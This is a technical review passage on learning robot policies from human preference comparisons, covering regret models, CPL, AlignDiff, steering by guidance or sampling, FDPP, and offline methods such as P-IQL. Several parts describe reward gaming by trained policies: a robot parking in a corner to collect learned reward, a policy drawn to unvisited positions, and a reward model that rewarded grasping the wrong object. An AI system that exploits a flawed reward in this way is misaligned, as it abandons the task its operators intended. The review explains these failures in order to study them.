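A learner can infer even less from perfectly consistent answers. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. A person who judges by reward alone ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, so the learner can't tell from these rankings whether to take it.

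### Rewards collected, or distance from the best?

So far the score has been the sum of rewards inside the segment. Researchers call this sum the partial return, and most work on reward learning assumes that people judge by it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour:

regret(ξ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

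P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁))

V\* is the expected return from a state if the robot acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\* is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference A\* = Q\* − V\* is an advantage, like the one in RECAP, but it is measured against the best behaviour, so it is never above zero.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the disagreement with a task that gives a reward only at the goal. Suppose an arm holding the red block is ten steps from completing the stack. It moves four steps closer in clip A and four steps further away in clip B. Neither clip contains a finished stack, so both partial returns are 0 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent, although most people would surely choose A.

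Now suppose the reward is 1 and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.9. At the start, the best behaviour is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. Clip A keeps the arm on schedule, so its regret is zero. After clip B the stack can be ready after 18 steps at the earliest, which is worth 0.9¹⁸ = 0.15, so the regret is 0.20 and A should be preferred. The formula gives A only a 55 per cent chance of being preferred, but this rises to 88 per cent if the reward is 10. Without the discount, clip B would have no regret either, because the arm could still turn round and finish.

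The partial-return and regret accounts also differ when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier example, a flick of the gripper earns 1 in one attempt out of ten, while a firm grasp always earns 0.9. If the annotator sees a successful flick, its partial return is higher than the grasp's, but its regret is 0.8 because a flick earns only 0.1 on average, while the grasp has no regret.

### The evidence from people

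Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The task was to drive a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. Of the 143 workers, 58 were excluded for failing a comprehension check and another 35 for preferring, at some point, to hit a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

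| Model of the answers | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits better, but neither account fits closely. Leaving ties aside, the other account's loss of 0.62 means it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 54 per cent, while regret's loss of 0.57 means about 57 per cent. A formula with freely adjustable weights had a loss of 0.55. It weighted the value of the final position almost as heavily as the rewards, as regret does, but the value of the starting position only about half as heavily. People apparently allow for a bad start, but less than the regret account predicts.

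With roughly 18 to 90 of these comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return model. With several hundred or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected extra data to help the partial-return model, which had produced policies worse than random driving on the first batch. They added pairs, including segments that ended at different times, to determine the penalty for each move.

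The van always went where the driver steered it, so this study could not test the claim about luck. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They found no clear sign that asking about good decisions moved the answers towards regret, but they had only ten people per group.

In their other experiments, without the tunnels, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Training people to calculate either quantity had a stronger effect. In a different game, the partial-return training still influenced people but the regret training did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out. Even so, the regret account fitted untrained people's answers better than the partial-return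 account fitted trained people's answers. Regret therefore seems the better description of how people answer by default, at least in small grid worlds whose rewards they have just learned. Robot video is a harder test because an annotator may not know what the best movement would have been.

### Whose idea of the best?

The main objection to regret is that a learner that interprets answers this way has to assume the person understands the environment correctly, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. This person prefers the clip that heads left, so a learner that knows the real grid will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

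An alternative score for a clip is the bootstrapped return, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end), where V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of the return after the clip ends. The learner fits r and V separately, so the person's false beliefs go into V and don't distort the reward. This provably recovers a suitable reward under two assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to their wider goals.

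Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward is weak evidence that people look ahead, although it has been cited as support. The 1,400 labels per task behind this finding came from a program that compared only the rewards inside each clip. The Knox data are better evidence.

*SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from segment preferences without a reward model, takes a middle position. It assumes that annotators imagine how the policy they are watching would continue, which requires less knowledge than identifying the best possible behaviour. The dispute also affects simulated experiments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories because scripted labels based on the partial returns of short segments do not match human judgements. However, comparing whole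 trajectories makes it harder to determine which steps led to the preference.

### From regret to a policy

The partial-return and regret accounts lead to the same loss. Each sums a quantity over the steps of each segment and passes the difference between the two sums through σ. That quantity is the reward under partial return and A\* under regret. If people judge by regret, a network fitted in the usual way learns A\*, even if its designers call the output a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mix-up as a possible reason why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. A\* already identifies the best action in every state, so reinforcement learning has little left to do.

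Hejna and colleagues go a step further and leave out the reward model. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), starts from a version of reinforcement learning that pays the policy for staying random as well as for earning reward:

maximise E Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α · log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here γ is the discount and α sets the value of randomness. The best policy for this objective is known to satisfy

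π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α), and therefore A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s)

Putting the right-hand side into the regret formula removes the advantage altogether. With ξ⁺ as the winner and ξ⁻ as the loser, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

Suppose each segment has three steps, and the policy gives each of the winner's actions a probability of 0.5 and each of the loser's 0.25. With α = 1 and no discount, the predicted chance of the recorded answer is 0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.25³), or 89 per cent. Training changes the policy's probabilities until such predictions fit the data. The added constant is also no longer a problem, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one and so cannot all rise together. The derivation slightly changes the meaning of regret, since "best" now refers to a mixture of reward and randomness that annotators presumably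 don't have in mind.

CPL's main tests used six simulated manipulation tasks, with preference labels that a program computed from an expert policy's estimates of regret. Because the labels were built to fit the regret account, the results show how well the loss works when that account is true. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the simulator's state. When the policy received camera images, CPL roughly matched a method that fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, and it trained 1.6 times as fast.

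CPL had mixed results in tests with human labels on simulated walking and hopping. It scored 109 against 89 for the reward-model method on one hopper dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walker dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single annotator who labeled the walker data followed fixed rules rather than judging by regret. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 human labels, so the researchers first trained a network to predict the annotator's choices and used it to label many more pairs.

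CPL's loss requires log π(a | s) for every recorded action. Diffusion policies do not provide this quantity, so CPL cannot train one without a substitute for it.

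## Conditioning and guiding generation with learned preferences

Conditioning doesn't need the probabilities that CPL requires, because the request is only an input to the network. However, Decision Diffuser's request was usually a return, and Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) criticize this approach for relying on manually defined rewards in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*.

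A score learned from comparisons can replace the return as the conditioning input. People who want different things can then use the same trained network by requesting different values.

### Requesting an attribute

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, built such a system for a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid. They asked people to compare clips on named attributes rather than overall quality. For the walker, these were speed, torso height, stride length, a preference for one leg, and "humanness", or how much it moves like a person. The method has four stages.

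1. People watch two clips of about three seconds each. For every attribute, they mark the clip that shows it more strongly, or mark the two as equal. A hundred crowd workers supplied 4,000 labels per robot.
2. A network reads a whole trajectory and outputs a strength for each attribute. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each attribute separately. The strengths are then rescaled, so that 0 is the weakest in the recordings and 1 the strongest.
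3. This network labels a large set of recordings, and a diffusion planner trains on them with the strengths v as an input. A mask m of ones and zeros tells the planner which attributes count. A separate mask is necessary because a strength of 0 is itself a request, for example for the slowest possible walk.
4. At run time the user sets v and m, and the planner generates several candidate plans by classifier-free guidance. The attribute network ranks them by their distance from the request:

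   ‖(v − ζ(ξ)) ∘ m‖²

Here ζ(ξ) contains the estimated strengths of plan ξ, and ∘ denotes entrywise multiplication. The robot takes the first step of the closest plan and then plans again.

If the user requests a speed of 0.9 and leaves the rest open, a plan with an estimated speed of 0.8 has a distance of 0.01 and ranks above a plan at 0.6, whose distance is 0.09.

In one test, the attribute network measured how well the robots met such requests. AlignDiff did better than three other ways of conditioning a policy, but the test favours it because the same network had chosen its plans. In a second test, the researchers set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 424 people sorted the resulting videos by how strongly they showed it. The sorting was 85 per cent accurate for AlignDiff planners trained on the crowd workers' labels, compared with 25 per cent for the next best method.

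Dong and colleagues also trained AlignDiff on scripted labels, based on quantities such as the simulated robot's speed and height, and sorting accuracy was 74 per cent. The human labels helped with the hopper and the walker but made almost no difference with the humanoid. No script could label humanness, which also needed the most data of any attribute. When the researchers cut the walker's training labels from 3,200 to 800, the network's accuracy on held-out human answers fell from 88 to 79 per cent for humanness and barely changed for the other attributes.

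The planner could produce this range of behaviour because its recordings already contained it. Dong and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train 32 separate policies for the walker and 40 for the humanoid, with rewards for randomly chosen speeds and heights. The comparisons gave users a convenient way to choose among behaviours that hand-written rewards had produced.

### Conditioning on being preferred

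*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) conditions diffusion policies and the flow-matching VLA π0.5 on a single label, "preferred", instead of named attributes. In each round, the policy makes a batch of attempts and a judge selects the best. The network trains on the selected attempts with a marker added to the instruction, and on all successful attempts so far without the marker. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the marker, and the guided policy produces the next batch.

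Let p be the policy's distribution over trajectories and g(ξ) the probability that the judge selects ξ. In an idealised analysis, guidance of strength ω gives the new distribution

q(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) · g(ξ)^ω

Suppose the robot lifts a cube high in one attempt out of ten. The judge selects all of those attempts and a third of the others. Imitating the selected attempts (ω = 1) raises the share of high lifts to 25 per cent. With ω = 2 the share is 50 per cent, and with ω = 5 it is 96 per cent. If the robot never lifts the cube high, however, p is zero for such lifts and no value of ω can produce one.

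A trained network is less strict than the formula, because it fits smooth distributions to a limited number of samples. For example, it might represent the lift heights of all attempts as a bell curve centred on 10 cm, and those of the selected attempts as an equally wide curve centred on 12 cm. Guidance with ω = 5 would then centre the lifts on 10 + 5 × (12 − 10) = 20 cm, which may be higher than any recorded lift. The data would not show whether the robot can still place the cube from that height.

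Rho and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting a cube on a plate with a real robot arm, then steered it towards higher lifts. Three rounds of 50 attempts raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and the policy still succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts in most rounds. In simulation, a program ranked the attempts by measured height. The real-robot experiment used the same criterion, but Rho and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program applied it.

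Results were worse in simulation, where the strongest steering of π0.5 lowered task success by 20 to 30 percentage points. On a task where the starting policy's movements hardly varied, success fell to roughly 30 per cent. A controlled test supports the idea that steering works better when the starting policy's movements are more varied. Two policies learned from demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm, with heights ranging from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for the first and from 14 to 16 cm for the second. Steering raised the first policy's carrying height to about 24 cm with over 85 per cent success, and the second's to only about 20 cm with roughly 50 per cent success.

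### Following the gradient of a preference score

PrefPI retrains the network in every round. Other methods freeze the policy and intervene only while it generates an action. One of these is classifier guidance that uses the gradient of a preference score R instead of the gradient of the estimated return.

Guiding generation with the gradient of a learned preference score R requires no probabilities and no change to the policy's weights, but the gradient has to be useful. If R was trained only on finished movements, its gradient may be meaningless for the noisy chunks of the early denoising steps. Engineers can train R on noisy chunks as well, or wait until denoising ends and adjust the finished sample.

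R may also favour a movement that the robot can't safely make. A penalty for unsafe movements is the obvious remedy, but its weight is hard to set. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, give the example of a delivery robot that should stay off lawns unless the alternative is a kerb it can't climb. A long route can accumulate so much lawn cost that it outweighs a weight chosen on short ones. They therefore put feasibility strictly first. With f as the cost of violating the preference and g now the cost of infeasible movement, the sampler moves the planned path against the direction

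d = ∇f + λ · ∇g

The method recomputes λ, the weight on reducing the cost g, at every update. If lowering the other cost, f, already lowers g enough, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to lower g at the required rate, at least for small steps. In one simulated delivery, this steering cut the distance driven on grass from 28.3 metres to zero. Jia and How specified both costs by hand rather than learning them from human comparisons, but a differentiable score learned from comparisons could replace f.

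*DynaGuide* (2025) steered an existing diffusion policy on a real robot by guiding its denoising, with up to 80 per cent success. The guidance gradient came from a dynamics model, which predicts the outcomes of actions, so the result supports the steering mechanism but doesn't test a learned preference score.

### Sampling several actions and choosing one

A scorer can also guide generation without a gradient. The policy generates several candidates for the same observation, the scorer ranks them, and the robot executes the highest-ranked one.

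In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on 20 million comparisons made by a program rather than people. The program took recorded demonstrations, sampled alternative actions from a policy, and labelled as the winner of each pair the action closer to the demonstrated one. At run time, the system draws a few actions from the policy, fits a bell curve to their movements, draws new candidates from that curve, and executes the highest-scoring one.

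In real-arm tests on four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the system succeeded in 60 per cent of 40 trials, compared with 35 per cent for the policy alone. That policy was OpenVLA, which outputs single actions as tokens, so the result doesn't carry over directly to action chunks from diffusion or flow matching.

The scripted labels can also be wrong when there are two good routes. Suppose the demonstrator passed a bottle on the left, at −1. A candidate at 0 hits the bottle, and a candidate at +1 passes safely on the right. The program labels the collision the winner because it is closer to the demonstration. A scorer trained on these labels learns to favor candidates close to what demonstrators did, which is only a rough substitute for what people prefer.

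*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence for flow-matching policies. The researchers sampled only two chunks from a frozen π0.5 and ranked them with a network of under a million parameters. They trained the network on success or failure labels instead of comparisons. An operator labelled each recorded attempt, and every movement in the attempt received the same label. The real-robot dataset included 150 of these attempts.

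On three real-world tasks with 50 trials each, the average success rate rose from 44.7 to 67.3 per cent. Placing a soft toy on a plate improved most, from 64 to 94 per cent, while the gain on a drawer task, from 38 to 52 per cent, could easily be due to chance. In simulation, the average rose only from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent. Choosing between the two candidates at random gave 77.5 per cent, so the gain came from the ranking rather than the extra sampling.

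Choosing among K samples from the policy can make an action at most K times as likely as before, even with a perfect scorer. Two candidates can therefore at most double the chance of a good chunk, although the benefit accumulates because the robot chooses again for every chunk. With 16 candidates, a perfect scorer finds a good one 97 per cent of the time if one sample in five is good, but less than 2 per cent of the time if one in a thousand is.

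Real scorers are also imperfect, especially in new situations. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that trained scorers fail to generalise to unseen conditions, although Kwok and colleagues' scorer did help with unfamiliar objects. The paper's method instead uses the VLA's own confidence, selecting the action whose probabilities differ most from those the model gives when part of its input is hidden. This can avoid hesitant actions, but it gives the user no way to express a preference.

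### Human input while the robot moves

A person can also steer the sampler directly. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) describes a method in which sketches and clicks bias the denoising. For instance, each denoising step can nudge the planned path towards a line the user has drawn. *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (2025) describes the aim of one such approach, Inference-Time Policy Steering, as matching the user's intent while keeping to the constraints of the data. This kind of input doesn't require collecting comparisons, but it applies only to the current attempt.

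AlignDiff allows a less direct form of live control, in which the user can change the requested strengths at any time. The system matches a typed sentence to the most similar one in a stored list. "Please move faster" moves the speed setting halfway from its current value to the maximum, so 0.5 becomes 0.75 and, if the request is repeated, 0.875. A person adjusted speed, torso height and stride in this way to guide the simulated walker across gaps and past obstacles that were absent from its training data, planning how to combine movements it had already learned.

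### When to steer and when to retrain

Steering is most useful when users' preferences change often. A new user can draw a line or change a setting without waiting for another training run, and if the policy is frozen, its original behaviour returns as soon as the steering stops. But the policy must already produce something close to the desired behaviour, and stronger steering is a poor substitute. Dong and colleagues found that larger guidance scales made their robots switch behaviour faster but could produce plans the robots couldn't carry out. Physical Intelligence's robots similarly became too aggressive under strong guidance.

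The control loop also limits how long steering can take. Hsieh and colleagues' arm executed eight actions per chunk at 15 actions a second, so the system had about half a second before it needed the next chunk. Their small scorer added 37 milliseconds to the median time per decision in simulation. When they gave the same choice to GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model, each decision took 7.4 seconds and the success rate was no higher. Kwok and colleagues' system needs about 650 milliseconds to sample and score 16 candidates for a single action. AlignDiff took 0.29 seconds per action with its standard settings, which is almost nine times too slow to control a robot at the 30 steps a second used in its videos.

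Retraining moves most of this computation out of the control loop, which makes it the better choice for a lasting preference that all users share. It can also be simple when good attempts are already common. Rho and colleagues started three simulated policies at roughly 50 per cent success and used the simulator's record of success as the preference. Repeatedly imitating the successful attempts, without guidance, slightly outperformed PrefPI on two of the three tasks. If none of a frozen policy's samples show the desired behaviour, a scorer cannot select it, and the robot needs new demonstrations or training that changes what it generates.

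## Learning a reward model from comparisons, then fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

One way to change what a policy generates is to learn a reward from comparisons, then train the policy on that reward with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues did this with conventional policies in 2017. FDPP (Fine-tuning Diffusion Policy with Human Preference), which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICRA robotics conference in 2025, applies the same two stages to diffusion policies.

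### A reward for single states

FDPP starts from a diffusion policy that has already learned the task from demonstrations. The policy runs in simulation, and a program draws random pairs of states from the recorded attempts. An annotator marks the better state in each pair or calls them equal. FDPP then trains a network r̂ to score states, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to single states instead of clips. Ties contribute nothing to the loss as printed in the paper, though they do in Christiano and colleagues' version.

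Single states work for preferences about position, since one image shows whether the gripper is in a forbidden part of the table. But unless the state includes velocities, it can't show whether a movement was fast or jerky, so this version of the method could not learn a preference for gentleness.

The policy outputs action chunks, so each chunk needs a score too. Chen and colleagues add up the rewards of the states that the robot passes through while executing it:

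r(S, A) = r̂(sₜ₊₁) + … + r̂(sₜ₊ₙ)

Here S is the recent history the policy sees, A is the chunk and n is the chunk's length. If the gripper spends three of eight steps at positions scored −2 and the other five at positions scored 1, the chunk's total reward is −1.

### Fine-tuning under a penalty

FDPP's second stage runs PPO and treats each of its 50 denoising steps per chunk as a decision, as DPPO does. Unlike DPPO's, FDPP's chain of decisions ends when the chunk is finished, so the update printed in the paper credits a chunk only for the states reached during that chunk. This is enough for learning to avoid a region, but a movement whose benefit appears two chunks later would get no credit for it.

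DPPO's reward measures success at the task. FDPP's reward covers only the new preference, and nothing in it tells the robot to finish stacking the blocks. The method therefore relies on a penalty for straying from the reference policy to preserve the original skill. Training maximises

J = E[r(S, A)] − α · Σₖ E[KL(p(Aᵏ⁻¹ | Aᵏ, S) ‖ p_ref(Aᵏ⁻¹ | Aᵏ, S))]

where α is the weight of the penalty. The paper prints a plus sign in front of α, both here and in the gradient, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. In the experiments a larger weight kept the policy closer to it, so the program must have subtracted the penalty.

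Each term in the sum compares two bell curves of equal spread σₖ, so it has a simple formula:

KL = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₖ²)

The means μ and μ_ref are the two networks' predictions for the next, slightly cleaner chunk. The sum over all steps is the divergence between whole denoising paths. It is never smaller than the divergence between the finished chunks, because two policies can reach the same chunk by different paths. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) states the same bound. The penalty can therefore overstate, but not understate, how much the robot's behaviour has changed.

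### Three preferences in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested FDPP on Push-T and on stacking a red block on a green one, with attempts limited to 200 steps. In Push-T the gripper had to stay out of a rectangle in the bottom right of the workspace. In stacking, one preference was for a small horizontal distance between the blocks' centres, and the other was for a small angle between the blocks. Each reward model learned from 1,024 pairs of states.

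| Preference | Feature, averaged over the attempt | Task success | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid the rectangle | 0 → 100% | 98 → 90% | 58 → 120 |
| Stacking: small distance | 6.28 → 3.17 cm | 88 → 92% | 122 → 131 |
| Stacking: small angle | 36.7 → 26.2° | 88 → 96% | 122 → 118 |

The paper's table caption and text disagree about what the Push-T percentage measures. In the caption, it measures the feature people wanted, but in the text, it is the share of attempts that enter the forbidden rectangle. If the text were correct, fine-tuning would have driven every attempt into the rectangle. The percentage is probably the share of attempts that stay out, since that fits the paper's conclusions and the longer attempts.

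A human annotator labelled the Push-T pairs, but the preference was a rule that a few lines of code could check. For stacking, the researchers based the labels on measured distance or angle. The results therefore show that a diffusion policy can follow a reward fitted to comparisons, but not that the method can capture a preference nobody knows how to measure.

The side effects depended on whether the preference conflicted with the task. Avoiding the rectangle forced the gripper to take a detour, which doubled the length of an attempt and may have caused some failures. A centred, well-aligned block is also stable, so the stacking preferences probably helped the robot succeed. Chen and colleagues write that stacking attempts also became shorter, but their figures show this only for the angle preference. They do not report how many test attempts the success rates are based on. If each policy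 had 50 attempts, the rise from 88 to 92 per cent would be two extra successes.

### How strong the penalty should be

For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward minus α times the KL divergence has a known form, which *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses to motivate its own method:

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / α)

Suppose the reference policy pushes through the forbidden rectangle nine times in ten and takes a detour one time in ten. Once in a million attempts, it abandons the block and parks in a far corner. Suppose the learned reward is 0 for the rectangle, 2 for the detour and 3 for the corner, which is furthest from the rectangle. The best policy depends on α as follows.

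| α | Through the rectangle | Detour | Parked in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 12% | almost never |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | almost never |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | almost never | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A heavy penalty for departing from the reference policy leaves the robot's behaviour almost unchanged. If the penalty is very light, a small gain in reward is enough to make the robot park, which the reference policy almost never did, and it stops doing its job. In Push-T, Chen and colleagues found that a large penalty weight kept the behaviour close to the original, while a small one caused a significant drop in success. They describe the effect on stacking as more complex.

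An α that suits one preference may not suit the next, because fitted rewards can differ in scale. Chen and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work, so an engineer has to try several values of α and check task success each time. Checking success requires a measure separate from the learned reward.

### Scores where nobody compared anything

Chen and colleagues plotted the learned Push-T reward for every gripper position. The reward is low in the forbidden rectangle, higher on the other side, and close to zero in positions the gripper never reached under the pretrained policy. These near-zero values don't reflect the annotator's preferences, because the annotator never judged those positions.

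Unvisited positions can still attract the policy. Suppose the reward network scores the rectangle at −2, the permitted side at 1 and unvisited positions at 0. Unvisited positions then score higher than the rectangle but lower than the permitted side. A second network that scores every visited position 3 lower, giving −5 and −2, fits the labels equally well, but unvisited positions now have the highest score. A policy trained only to maximize reward would go there and stay. Networks usually start with outputs near zero, which makes the first outcome more likely, but the labels don't rule out the second.

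Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for high scores, including mistaken ones. The KL penalty reduces this danger by keeping the robot near states like those the annotator compared. As another safeguard, Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons as the policy changed, whereas FDPP fits its reward model before fine-tuning begins.

A learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour that looks familiar. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with reinforcement learning, using either their own reward model, also called Robometer, or an earlier one, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the system ended the attempt as a success and training reinforced the mistake. The success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer.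 On a two-stage task, RoboReward did not improve on the starting policy's 20 per cent, while Robometer reached 70 per cent.

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found similar errors in three other general-purpose reward models. It measured how often the models ranked two robot attempts in the same order as human evaluators did. The models matched the human ranking 72 to 77 per cent of the time for picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards.

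Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data and report that showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people. FDPP's Push-T samples probably have the same shortage, because the policy that produced them succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

### Learning from recordings alone

Unlike FDPP, which needs new attempts throughout training, Preference-IQL (P-IQL) learns from a fixed set of recordings, which makes it safer for a physical robot. It fits a reward model to comparisons between recorded segments, uses that model to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then runs implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2021. Hejna and colleagues used P-IQL as the reward-model method in their tests of CPL.

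IQL evaluates only recorded actions, which keeps its critic from relying on inflated estimates for actions that nobody recorded. It trains a network V for states and a network Q for actions, with the losses

L_V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = (r̂ + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 when V is higher than Q and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V approaches the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so V moves towards the value of the better actions. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, V settles at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

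The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β · (Q − V)). With β = 3, an action with Q − V = 1 counts about 20 times as much as one with Q − V = 0. A diffusion policy can apply these weights to its denoising errors, so it doesn't need to compute action probabilities.

The policy learns only from recorded actions, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than a policy trained with PPO. It can still copy a recorded movement that the reward model scores too highly. It can join good parts of different attempts, but it can't discover a movement missing from the data.

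Two real-robot experiments ran IQL on learned rewards and got opposite results. In one, Liang and colleagues trained on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations of two tasks with a small robot arm. Their reward model led to a success rate about 2.4 times as high as the best alternative reward did. A program, not people, generated the comparisons used to train the reward model.

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a diffusion policy to peel apples and potatoes, using a reward model trained on one expert's scores for thickness and overall quality rather than on comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 60 per cent of trials on apples and 80 per cent on potatoes. Although the reward model ranked more than 90 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, the policy fine-tuned with weights from implicit Q-learning (IQL) failed all five trials on each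 food. Weighting actions directly by the learned reward, without a critic, gave 100 per cent success on both.

The critic may not explain the whole gap. The successful method also froze the diffusion policy and trained a small network to correct its actions. When Lin and colleagues used the same reward to fine-tune the diffusion policy directly, success fell to 0 per cent on apples and 40 per cent on potatoes. An accurate reward model evidently doesn't guarantee a good policy, but five trials per condition are too few to show which part of the training matters most.

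### Learned rewards on real robots

FDPP's experiments were all in simulation. Later work has applied learned rewards to real robots and VLAs, often using a method other than PPO in the second stage. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) rejects PPO, which needs too many attempts for real robots.

Liang and colleagues' online experiment followed the original route most closely. It kept the flow-matching VLA π0 frozen and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that chose π0's starting noise. Since π0 still turned the noise into movement, the robot was less likely to stray far from its existing skills. The rise from 20 to 85 per cent took at most 45 minutes, and the result was measured over 20 trials. The experiment is good evidence for reinforcement learning with a learned reward, but it used no human preferences. A program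 made Robometer's comparisons by pairing expert demonstrations with failures, videos of other tasks and clips that ran partly backwards. Robometer also learned from progress labels.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with FDPP, did use human comparisons in its work with a real humanoid robot. One expert compared 100 pairs of whole attempts, which deliberately included failures, and judged grasps, smoothness and safety as well as completion. GPT-5.5 proposed 12 sequences of step-by-step rewards for each attempt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the sequences that best reproduced the expert's choices.

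The researchers could not use PPO because the main policy, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, accepted training data but gave no access to its weights or action probabilities. They used advantage conditioning instead, as RECAP does, and labelled a chunk "positive" if its learned return was in the top 30 per cent of chunks that began in similar-looking situations. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93 to 100 per cent at packing a box, from 70 to 98 per cent at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53 to 96 per cent at passing a plate between hands. With π0.5, the same procedure raised plate-passing success from 5 to 30 per cent, though the paper elsewhere reports 46 per cent for π0.5.

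It is unclear how much the expert's 100 answers contributed. Each attempt appeared in roughly one pair, and with 12 candidate reward sequences for each attempt, it was probably easy to find a combination that matched the expert's answer. GPT-5.5 and the written scoring instructions may therefore have determined most of the reward. The main alternative the researchers tested, copying only the best attempts, used the same reward model, so comparing the two methods can't show how much the expert's answers mattered.

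Torne and colleagues tested reward models fitted to people's overall preferences more directly. They trained π0.5 on four tasks with a real arm, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate, and conditioned it on the learned reward. Average success was 33 or 34 per cent, depending on the number of labels, compared with 31 per cent for plain imitation and 37 per cent for imitation that added the robot's own successful attempts.

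They attribute the weak result to ambiguous comparisons. One attempt might move the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators struggle to say which is better overall. When people compared attempts separately on qualities such as hygiene, speed and smoothness, and the policy received a score for each, average success was 38 percentage points higher than with the next best method.

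## Training a diffusion policy directly on comparisons

The reward models in the previous section were used only to train a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a classification loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed it for language models, where a person compares two answers to the same prompt. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), dropping the reward model and the reinforcement learning makes training much simpler to implement and more stable. DPO also needs only recorded pairs, so a robot doesn't have to practise during training.

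### From a penalised reward to a loss on the policy

For a robot, the observation O replaces the prompt and the action chunk A replaces the answer. DPO starts, as FDPP does, from a reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

J = E[r(O, A)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

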